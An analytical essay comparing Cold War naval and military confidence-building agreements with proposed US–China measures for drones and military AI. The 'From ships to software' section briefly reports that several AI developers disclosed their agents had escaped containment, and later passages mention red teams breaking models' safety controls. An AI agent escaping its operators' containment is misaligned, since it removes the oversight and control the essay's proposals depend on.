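The Soviet Navy broke the rules, sometimes flagrantly. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves 1993) reports that in August 1979 Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six violations by Soviet ships and aircraft in eight days and two more before the end of the month.

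The naval historian Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes the argument that followed in Washington. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. Cifrino also pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations, so the many violations that month were a reason to go. The delegation went and presented its complaints but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital.

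In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then obstructed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested under the agreement. The commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled telling the Soviets, "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said that "they did." This episode is better evidence than the annual totals because it connects a specific complaint to its result.

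The agreement could not prevent the Black Sea bumping of 12 February 1988. The American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. Moscow held that foreign warships needed permission to enter, but under Washington's reading of the law any ship could pass through peacefully. A Soviet frigate warned the *Caron* by radio that it was "authorized to strike" and then hit it. A second frigate hit the *Yorktown* and disabled two of its missiles.

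The *Caron* reported this as a violation of the 1972 agreement, but there had been no misunderstanding, because the Soviet captains announced what they were going to do and then did it. The agreement covered behaviour "on and over the high seas", while the dispute was about whose waters these were. The two governments settled it only in September 1989, when Moscow accepted that warships may pass through territorial waters without notice or permission.

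### Why two hostile navies kept to it

CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, cites the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones's conclusion that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe after the agreement but did not stop. Lynn-Jones titled his 1985 article *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, and the low publicity probably helped. Officers who had to deal with the problem at sea discussed it among themselves, with little need to impress anyone.

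Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* describes how this began. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets, to accept that the Russians might be right and to be completely honest with them. On the first morning, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, the head of the Soviet delegation, demanded to know where his luggage was. It had missed a connection in New York. Weinel answered that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, though he later could not explain why he said this. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was.

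The Soviet Navy, long overshadowed by the army, also gained status from having its own direct relationship with the US Navy. Edward Melanson, a captain who served on several American delegations, thought this was why Soviet admirals worked so hard to save the agreement after 1983. At the 1980 review, they kept reminding their guests that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

Both navies had crews at risk and complaints to raise. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Soviets objected to how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

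The agreement needed no inspectors because a ship's crew buzzed by a bomber knew exactly what had happened and usually had photographs. Breaking the rules also brought little reward. A pilot might frighten a crew or learn something about a radar, but this did not make his country stronger.

### Why the American and Chinese versions have done less

The United States and China have signed similar documents. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provided for annual meetings, as the Incidents at Sea Agreement had, but did not include detailed rules for captains. The two militaries could use it to discuss the 2001 collision near Hainan, but their special meeting about the collision took place five months later, in Guam. In 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. That year the American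 and Chinese defence ministries also signed a memorandum, which refers to the code, on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet.

As written, these rules resemble those of 1972. An earlier version of the code already included guidance for ships on surveillance to keep clear, advice against mock attacks, and a common set of signals. Dangerous encounters continued anyway. Shugart cites a near-collision between American and Chinese warships in 2018 and an unsafe pass in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. The wording of the rules is therefore unlikely to be the problem.

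Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who had worked on the 1998 negotiations, argued in 2012 against signing a copy of the Soviet agreement with China, mainly because of China's position on the law of the sea. The Soviet Union had a global navy and wanted free passage as much as the United States did. China claims the right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing, oil and other resources. Most of the dangerous encounters happen there. He thought Beijing wanted to end American surveillance near its coast and had little interest in making it safer. He expected China to use any negotiation to demand a stand-off distance, as the Soviets had, and doubted that American negotiators would refuse a second time.

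He also pointed out that an agreement between navies would not cover most of the harassment. In March 2009 one Chinese navy ship, two other government vessels and two cargo ships surrounded the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable it was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop. Two months later Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of another surveillance ship, whose unarmed crew turned a water hose on them.

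Pedrozo's other objections look weaker now. He thought the agreement would flatter a navy that was no match for the American one, but China, which had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote, now has three. Melanson's account also suggests that prestige helped keep the Soviet Navy to the rules, so the flattery Pedrozo objected to may be partly useful. He considered existing international rules sufficient and a Cold War-style agreement needlessly hostile, but the Pentagon signed the 2014 memorandum two years later without treating China as an enemy.

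Pedrozo's list of broken promises is harder to answer. He cites Chinese research voyages in Japanese waters without the notice that a 2001 agreement required, and Chinese use of force against Vietnamese fishing boats despite a 2002 declaration of restraint. One reply is that even a broken agreement can limit damage. India and China had agreed to keep weapons away from their disputed border, and when their soldiers clashed there in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. But CNAS also warns that one violation can weaken compliance with everything else and serve as an excuse to retaliate in a crisis.

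The legal objection is still the most serious, but it may not be permanent. Moscow changed its position on passage in 1989, and Pedrozo himself thinks China might do the same as its navy sails farther from home. Until then, the American and Chinese navies lack the belief the Americans and Soviets shared, that both sides had a right to be where they met.

### An autonomous incidents agreement

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 agreement for machines. They argued that a human captain can act sensibly on an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", while an autonomous ship would follow its programming even where its commander would have wanted something else. Language models have since become much better at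 interpreting broad instructions, which weakens the argument. But a model that interprets an order correctly may still fail to carry it out reliably in a crisis, and many drones run on much simpler software.

The proposed "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" also drew on maritime prize law, the rules that European states developed for warships and licensed private raiders. Those captains spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so the law set out in advance which ships they could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat a captured crew. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is in a similar position.

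The agreement would set out how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near foreign forces, and governments would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas. Military officers would consult on problems, perhaps over a hotline. Governments would have to write the rules down, though not necessarily in a binding treaty. The rules should deal with how drones move, because outsiders nearby can see a drone's movements but can't inspect its software.

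Horowitz and Scharre preferred rules that a side would harm itself by breaking. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for example, gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end. A government could also declare that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will always fire back. If every government did this, no machine would start a battle, as long as each machine could recognise an attack correctly.

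Two proposed additions to the Incidents at Sea rules would address autonomous systems. Vessels could use paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are, and governments could keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. However, even operators have misunderstood their own automated systems, and a foreign crew that trusts a marking and misreads it could be worse off than with no marking. Exclusion also has a drawback, because the areas where it would help most are often claimed by several states, and a state that withdraws its drones may seem to be giving up its claim.

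They also drew a warning from prize law, which broke down in the First World War because obeying it was too dangerous for submarines. A submarine could comply only by surfacing before an attack, which exposed it to gunfire.

Founders Pledge, which also employs Ruhl, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. According to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, one workshop guest thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before. Shugart's 2024 report turned the idea into draft provisions. He recommends that the United States and its allies first adopt rules for uncrewed vessels on their own, then propose small amendments to the existing agreements with China, and only then seek a broader agreement. This would set common radio frequencies, forbid blinding a drone's navigation sensors, and keep nuclear weapons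 off uncrewed craft. Either side could suspend most of it at any time.

Shugart also sorts the possible rules by whether the other side could check compliance. The other side can observe a drone's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons, but not whether a person is steering it or how it has been instructed to respond to an attack. It can also be unclear who owns the drone, since the US Navy has hired privately operated drone boats in the Persian Gulf. Pedrozo's problem with fishing boats would also arise with autonomous ones.

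Other writers have taken up the proposal. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument that now is a good time for such rules, because the technology is good enough to matter but its military uses are not yet settled. Stokes and Remler (2026) see a chance for Trump to set the rules for military AI.

Removing the crew weakens one of the reasons the original agreement worked. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) argues that the fighter's behaviour would have broken the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The pilot risked only his own life. A commander may see harassing a drone as a low-risk way to send a message, and Shugart thinks governments might value drones in a crisis for that reason.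 An opponent might also provoke a drone to learn how its software reacts.

### From ships to software

AI agents already work inside computer networks, where no ship or aircraft is involved. The table shows one possible way to adapt the 1972 rules to drones and to agents. The drone column draws partly on Shugart's recommendations.

| Rule of 1972–73 | Uncrewed ships and aircraft | AI agents in networks |
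|---|---|---|
| Follow the common traffic code | Program the same right-of-way rules | No common code exists yet |
| Keep clear of formations | Keep clear of crewed ships, carriers above all | Stay out of nuclear command and missile-warning systems |
| No simulated attacks | No attack runs; no blinding of sensors | No planting of code that could disable a system |
| Use recognised signals | Lights, radio identification, a signal for loss of control | A digital signature that names the owner |
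| Announce hazards three to five days ahead | Announce drone exercises in busy waters | Announce tests that might spread to outside networks |
| Report incidents through naval attachés | Use the existing military contacts | Use the AI incident channel |
| Review the rules every year | Add drones to the US–China maritime talks | Hold a yearly meeting of the people who run the agents |
| No mock attacks on civilian ships | The same, for airliners as well | Leave hospitals, banks and power grids alone |

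As the drone column shows, the old rules need only modest changes to cover drones. Several entries in the agent column would fail in practice, even though that column looks just as tidy.

The signals rule depends on ships wanting other ships to recognise them. After the 1988 bumping, the *Caron*'s crew could report the hull number of the ship that hit them. An AI agent has no hull number or flag, and the server it works from may belong to a company that is unaware of it. Lawful commercial agents could carry a digital signature, but a spying agent would be useless if its signature identified its owner.

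A sealed mark would solve a small part of this. Before launching an agent, its owner makes up a secret phrase and uses it to compute a code from which nobody can recover the phrase. The agent leaves this code in the records of every system it enters. The code doesn't identify the owner, but if the agent goes astray, the owner can reveal the phrase, and the other side can recompute the code and check that it matches. A government that wanted to admit an accident could therefore prove that the agent was its own, but the mark wouldn't expose a government that preferred to stay silent.

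The agreement's approach to distance would be harder to adapt to autonomous systems. In 1972 a spy ship could do its job from a mile away, so the navies could accept spying while agreeing not to come too close. An AI agent has to be inside a computer to read what is on it. Networks also have no equivalent of the high seas, because every machine is on some country's territory and belongs to somebody. American and Chinese negotiators would have to say which intrusions they could tolerate, and neither government is likely to sign a text that accepts any.

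Rules could distinguish surveillance from attack by what an agent does once it is inside a system. Copying files would count as surveillance, and changing or deleting them would count as an attack. But the access that lets an agent read a file often lets it delete the file too, so defenders can't tell whether it was sent to spy or to attack. A list of systems that agents may not enter is simpler, and Jiang and Sisson's proposals to protect nuclear command systems suggest this approach.

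The 1972 rules also relied on a commander at the scene. A captain has to judge the wind, the speed and the other ship to decide what "well clear" means, and an admiral can reprimand a captain who judges badly. An agent's operator sets a goal and may be asleep when the agent does something dangerous. Developers can send a correction to every copy of an agent within minutes, much faster than a navy can retrain its captains, but they cannot be certain a trained model will obey a new rule in every situation. According to CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had escaped containment.

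A more practical rule might require each government to stop an agent promptly once the other side complains about it. The defenders can measure how long the agent kept going after their complaint, whereas nobody abroad can check whether an operator was on duty. The agreement worked roughly this way in 1983, when Soviet ships stopped interfering after the Americans protested. A government would still have to admit that it controlled the agent, so the rule suits accidents much better than espionage.

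Secrecy also changes the incentives. At sea, both crews know an incident has happened, and the offender gains little from it. An intruder in a network may stay hidden for months and keep access that could be valuable in a war. Horowitz and Scharre's submarine example fits this case closely, because an agent that announced itself would lose the concealment that makes it useful. Rules therefore have a fair chance of working against careless or runaway agents, but probably not against those deployed deliberately and in secret.

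### Who would attend the annual review

The yearly meeting may be the easiest part of the agreement to copy, since it doesn't depend on signal flags or distances between ships. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for regular contact in the title of their paper, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) give the fullest recent proposal for what experts might discuss. They don't mention the naval agreement. Their Cold War precedent is the American decision to share with Moscow some technology for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They want a narrow conversation about how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, and they want it to continue whatever the state of relations.

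Knight and Singer draw a line that would have suited Weinel. Each side would explain how it runs its tests but keep what they reveal to itself. American and Chinese experts could compare ways of organising red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safety controls, without describing the tricks that succeed. They could discuss how to run a laboratory study of whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless substitutes. They could also discuss filters that sit outside a model, but not methods that require access to its inner workings. Knight and Singer think Washington has a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards. They cite US government research in which a DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models did.

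Such talks would make models safer against criminals and terrorists, who threaten both countries. But they would not address what American and Chinese agents do to each other, and the naval reviews dealt only with that kind of incident between the two sides. To address it, each delegation would have to bring complaints, with dates and computer records, and be ready to hear the other's.

Knight and Singer would include experts outside government but close to it, such as members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. These experts understand the models, but they can't order a military unit to change its behaviour. In 1973 Weinel and Alekseyev represented the services whose ships were colliding. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are the two countries' military cyber forces, which have the most to lose by discussing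 what their agents do.

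## What did advance notice and observation achieve, and what is the AI equivalent?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement applied once ships had met. Advance notice and observation deal with an earlier stage, when outsiders can't tell whether an army is preparing for an exercise or an attack. Either way, it moves tanks towards a border, calls up reservists and tests its radios.

Governments can mistake invasion preparations for an exercise, or an exercise for preparations to attack. In the summer of 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, and in August its forces invaded. In November 1983 NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert, although historians disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared an attack.

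American and Chinese officials could make the same mistake. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. Under its military measures, which the smaller European countries had pressed for, a government planning a manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops would tell all the others at least 21 days ahead, giving its purpose, area, dates and strength. Under the Act, this notice "rests upon a voluntary basis". The government could also invite observers, but it chose how many and what they saw.

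Eleven years later the same 35 states adopted much stricter rules, which CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) sets out. (The CSCE was the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, the negotiating forum that had produced the Helsinki Accords.)

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for a sea landing or parachute drop |
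| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km deep along the European frontier | The whole European part |
| Observers | At the host's discretion | The host must invite up to two from every state to the larger exercises |
| Very large exercises | No special rule | Above 40,000 troops, only if listed by the previous November; above 75,000, only if announced a year before that |
| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |
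| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding |

"Politically binding" means that governments committed themselves publicly but did not sign a treaty for their parliaments to ratify.

Inspection was the largest change. A government that doubted another's compliance named an area and gave its reasons. The other government had to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons, but the dispute could not delay the visit. A team of up to four people had 48 hours to inspect the area by land, by air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. They could not enter military installations or vehicles, and no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, negotiators spent many hours on the flying arrangements alone, so that an American team flying over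 the Soviet Union would go exactly where it wanted.

The rules had an obvious gap. If a commander ordered a snap exercise, without warning even the troops taking part, his government had to give notice only when it began.

The states were slow to reach agreement at Stockholm. A review conference in Belgrade in 1977–78 achieved little. The next, in Madrid, ended in 1983 with a mandate that any new measures be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe. Talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984, when East-West relations were very poor, and serious drafting began only at the end of 1985, around the time Reagan first met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in the late summer of 1986. The final text is dated 19 September, the official deadline, but the delegates stopped the clock and finished on the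 22nd.

The Helsinki measures were weak, but they included a numerical threshold. Negotiators at Stockholm could argue about whether to lower it from 25,000 troops to 13,000, and they could see from a decade of notices what governments left out. The US–China agreement of September 2026 contains no numbers that a later conference could tighten.

### Did the measures make Europe safer?

The Helsinki version failed an early test. In September 1981, while the Polish trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule, the Soviet Union held a very large exercise near Poland. It announced the exercise but not the number of troops, the detail that Poland's neighbours most needed. The United States protested that this broke the Final Act, but it had no right to send observers.

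In August 1987 American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk, the first inspection under the Stockholm rules. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had predicted that no state could mass its forces without having to account for them promptly and admit inspectors, which would reduce the remote risk of a surprise attack. That reasonably describes how the rules worked on paper. It is harder to show that they prevented anything, because by 1987 the Soviet government had little wish to attack Western Europe.

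Sceptics think such measures follow good relations and do little to create them. The researcher Marie-France Desjardins warned in 1996 against overselling them. The timing at Stockholm supports her, since the important concession came after Gorbachev had decided to improve relations with the West. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a similar point about AI in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, writing that any confidence-building between China and the United States requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

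INSS's *To Prevent a Great Power War* (2026) summarises the opposite case, made by Tom Lynch of the US National Defense University. Lynch agrees that the conditions for US–Chinese arms control are missing, but thinks the two countries could soon agree on modest military measures, which could build the trust needed for later steps.

The sceptics are probably right about when governments adopt demanding measures, but the measures can still be useful afterwards. A notice can clear up a misunderstanding between governments that dislike each other, as long as neither wants a war, but it will not stop a government that does. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded about two weeks later. Its silence was somewhat useful as evidence that it planned to invade, though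 Western intelligence agencies had already concluded that it did.

Thomas Shugart is also cautious in his review of the history for CNAS (2024). He finds that successful confidence-building measures have been rare, and sees most promise in those that the other side can verify and that build on existing safety rules at sea and in the air.

Two limits of the European rules matter for AI. The rules covered only forces "in the field", so they would not have applied to an exercise like Able Archer, which involved headquarters staff and very few troops. And a notice explains an event, but not the policy behind it. China gave the United States some warning before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed this. But when China carried out another Pacific test in July 2026, Perry World House took it as a sign of how unsure outsiders still are about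 why China is expanding its nuclear forces.

### What the AI proposals would disclose

Michael Horowitz and other scholars began proposing confidence-building measures for military AI around 2020. The fullest early list for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, came from a workshop that OpenAI held with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the workshop's proceedings, lists crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their risks, watermarks that show where content came from, joint attempts to break models' safeguards, table-top exercises, and shared data and tests. Either companies or governments could carry them out. The participants expected such measures to suit AI because governments can change them quickly, and because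 they can start small and grow into formal rules. Cold War confidence-building measures grew this way between Helsinki and Stockholm, though it took eleven years.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) reached a similar starting point in a 2022 framing paper by Ioana Puscas, which the workshop drew on. AI is an enabling technology that armies use for many tasks, and talks about particular weapons miss most of them. For example, a program that summarises intelligence reports is not a weapon, but its mistakes could help start a war. UNIDIR's later work therefore sorted the problem by type of risk. Some come from the technology itself, such as malfunctions, hacking and operators who trust a system too much. Others arise between states, such as miscalculation, escalation and the spread of dangerous abilities. This sorting helps in choosing measures, because a report on a malfunction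 needs different contents and readers from a notice meant to prevent a miscalculation.

The table sets out five measures that writers have proposed or that follow closely from the European rules.

| Measure | What one side discloses | Who receives it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Start date, rough size, civilian or military purpose | The other government | When a stronger model may appear |
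| Sharing of incidents | What the system did, the harm and the repair | The other government, or a neutral body that removes names | Weaknesses that other systems may still have |
| Exchange of testing methods | How testers look for dangerous abilities | Government testers and chosen experts | Which dangers worry the other side, and what its tests miss |
| Joint exercises | Decisions in an invented crisis | The players in the room | How officials judge a threat, and who approves a response |
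| Published military AI policies | Which decisions need a human, and who approves new systems | Everyone | Official doctrine, but not whether units follow it |

Shared incident reports would explain what went wrong, weeks after the urgent and possibly incomplete alerts sent over the AI incident channel. In aviation, American pilots send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and passes on the lessons. Pilots can be frank because NASA does not license them. An American and a Chinese developer might report to a neutral body on the same terms. Military units would be much more reluctant, because an enemy could use an account of how an AI system failed to make it fail again.

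The two teams in Swaine's simulation presumably learned something about how the other reads a military signal, and serving officials would learn it more directly. Those officials would also show each other what they regard as a threat, so governments usually send retired officers and academics to joint exercises instead. This protects secrets, but the people who would make the decisions don't learn how the other side reads signals.

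The United States and China already have a framework for exchanging policies. In 2014, alongside the memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, their defence ministries signed another on notifying each other of major military activities. One annex covers new security policies and strategies, and another covers observing exercises. Both are voluntary. The ministries could use the first annex to explain the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, Bessent described it as an understanding that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which doesn't specify what counts as major or what the human has to do. Each ministry could publish a list of the actions that need a person's approval. This would reveal very little, and would at least let each side see whether the two lists matched.

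CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) makes the political case that such measures can prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. Lonergan judges the US–China dialogue in the same way. Since it would not change which country is ahead in AI, she thinks it is more useful to ask whether a voluntary, non-binding step like this can reduce the risk of accidental escalation than to treat it as arms control.

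Lonergan also points out that Chinese officials see AI as a danger to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. This could complicate almost every row of the table. A chatbot that criticises the party might count as a serious incident in Beijing and as normal behaviour in Washington, so a shared test for "harmful" output would have to leave out criticism of the party.

There is also no agreed way to decide which dangers to tackle first. Xiao quotes Melanie Sisson as observing that nobody has a widely accepted method for estimating the likelihood of any kind of AI-powered military crisis. The negotiators at Stockholm had an easier task because they all feared the same event, a large surprise attack on land.

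### Bessent's exchange on testing

A senior American official has said to expect only two of these measures, the incident channel and the exchange of testing methods. In his New York speech of 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. He added that they would also exchange best practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

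If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. But once a developer has published an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies.

The workshop's proceedings give a reason to think such an exchange is possible. Shoker and colleagues argue that research into making models safe is separate from research into making them more capable, so governments can cooperate on safety and keep the rest to themselves. They note that companies often publish their safety tests for this reason. The distinction is useful, but the two kinds of research overlap more than Shoker and colleagues suggest. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. A test for whether a model can help design a pathogen has to include some knowledge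 of how to design one.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a more self-interested argument from former American officials, that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send delegates who know little.

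It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This may be why the White House text of the same week referred to a "next exchange". The setting also suggests that AI is being handled by trade officials, who are used to bargaining over tariffs and would need to bring in the people who test models.

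At Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In AsiaOne's report of the results, Bessent did not mention testing but described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced an exchange of testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

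### Would notice of a training run help a rival?

Opponents of disclosure fear that it helps a rival catch up or makes the side that keeps its word complacent. Advance notice of large training runs is a good test case for both fears because it closely resembles advance notice of military manoeuvres.

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to give 42 days' notice of every training run above a certain size. Each notice includes the developer's name, a two-week period in which the run will start, its size within one of a few broad bands, and whether the model is for civilian or military use. It omits the data, the method and the location.

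A Chinese developer reading an American notice would learn roughly when a stronger competitor might appear, which has some commercial value because the developer could bring forward its own release. But it would not learn how to build the model, or gain the advanced chips and technical knowledge it mainly needs to catch up. If notices gave exact amounts of compute instead of bands, a rival could compare those amounts with the finished models' test scores and work out how efficiently each American company trains. With wide bands, the first fear looks exaggerated.

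The second fear, that analysts would be lulled, is more serious, but it would come true only if they took finding nothing as reassurance when they had little chance of finding anything. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that American analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is hiding a large military training run, and then find no sign of one. If their satellites and agents would have spotted such a run eight times out of ten, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. If they would have spotted it only once in ten, it falls only to about 28 per cent. A tank division on the move is close to the first case, while a training run inside a data centre that is busy anyway may be closer to the second. The real chance of detection depends on how much of a country's compute outsiders can track.

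The measure's main weakness, more than either fear, is that training runs lack the two features that made notice of manoeuvres useful. An exercise can look like an attack, and the troops went home when it ended. Nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack, and the developer finishes with a stronger model. An official in Beijing who learned that the largest American run so far would begin in six weeks might well respond by asking for more chips.

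A closer equivalent to notice of manoeuvres would cover military activity that the other side can see and might misread. For example, the US military might test defensive AI agents on a network connected to the internet, knowing that some of their probes could reach Chinese servers. It could tell Beijing the hours of the test and the addresses the traffic would come from. This would reveal that the test existed but not how the agents worked, and Chinese technicians could check that the probes started and stopped on time. They would still have to block the traffic during the announced hours, because the test could be cover for an attack, as the 1968 exercises were for the invasion of Czechoslovakia.

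## What were broad pledges of restraint worth?

In 1972 and 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two documents that promised general restraint. These promises were much vaguer than the Stockholm rule requiring 42 days' notice of a military exercise, where a government either sends the notice or doesn't. The American and Chinese pledges on military AI are more like those two documents than the Stockholm rules.

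### What the two documents promised

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles in Moscow on 29 May 1972. According to American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy*, the Soviet government wrote the draft and the Americans accepted it without significant changes. The twelve points, which appear in full in "The World and Japan" Database's *Basic Principles of Relations* (1972), range from arms limits to tourism. In the most ambitious points, on general conduct, both governments pledged to base their relations on "peaceful coexistence", "always exercise restraint" and do their utmost to avoid military confrontations. They recognised that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" were inconsistent with these aims, and accepted a special responsibility to prevent conflicts that would raise international tension.

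The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) began as a Soviet proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. Kissinger disliked it because NATO relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to deter a larger Soviet army, and because China would have felt exposed. He spent about a year changing the text, with considerable help from British diplomats. In the final text, the two governments set themselves the objective of removing the danger of nuclear war. Each agreed to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies or any other country "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". If a risk of nuclear conflict appeared, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations". Article VI left their obligations to allies unchanged.

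Neither document provided for inspectors or for anyone to judge complaints. Inspectors would have had little to check, because whether a government has sought "unilateral advantage" depends on its motives, which neither inspectors nor satellites can observe. The duty to consult came closest to being verifiable, since each government would know whether the other had got in touch. But each decided for itself whether a risk of nuclear conflict had appeared, and therefore whether it had to consult.

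### Words with two meanings

To most Americans, "peaceful coexistence" meant leaving each other alone. In Soviet doctrine it meant that capitalism and socialism would continue their struggle by means short of war between the major powers. Those means included support for "national liberation" movements, so a Soviet official could arm guerrillas in Africa and believe he was keeping the agreement.

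The sentence about unilateral advantage caused similar trouble. In February 1973, Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet specialist on the United States, contrasted it with the American "dogma" of needing military superiority (*Arbatov on Soviet-American Relations*). He treated the documents as a contract in which the United States had changed direction. American officials thought the sentence would restrain the Soviet Union from exploiting conflicts in poorer countries. Each government could therefore read it as a promise made mainly by the other.

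The 1973 agreement was similarly ambiguous. Moscow wanted it to be as close as possible to a mutual renunciation of nuclear weapons. Kissinger had widened it to cover force of any kind, so that a Soviet attack on China or Western Europe would break the agreement and free the United States from it.

### The October war

On 6 October 1973, less than four months after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the second document, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned a few days earlier that war was coming. They flew Soviet families out of Egypt and Syria but did not warn Washington. Many Americans thought this broke the promise to prevent dangerous conflicts. The Soviet side could answer that Brezhnev had warned Nixon in June, the day after the signing, that the Middle East would explode without a settlement. The agreement did not define how specific a warning had to be.

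The Soviet Union flew weapons to Egypt and Syria, and the United States flew weapons to Israel. Kissinger went to Moscow at Brezhnev's invitation, and they drafted a ceasefire that the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. Fighting resumed, and Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire, adding that he might have to consider acting alone if Washington refused.

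That night Nixon's senior advisers, meeting while he slept, raised the alert level of American forces around the world, including nuclear forces, without telling Moscow. Their reply, sent in Nixon's name, rejected the proposal and warned that Soviet troops acting alone would violate both the 1972 principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement. The alert surprised the Soviet leaders, who decided not to answer with one of their own. Egypt dropped its request for Soviet and American troops, and the UN sent peacekeepers from smaller countries.

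The two governments did consult, as Article IV required, and Kissinger's trip to Moscow is the best example. They also armed opposite sides and threatened each other. The alert and Egypt's change of mind explain the end of the crisis much better than the pledges do. Nixon's advisers evidently did not expect citing Article II to be enough.

### Did the pledges do harm or good?

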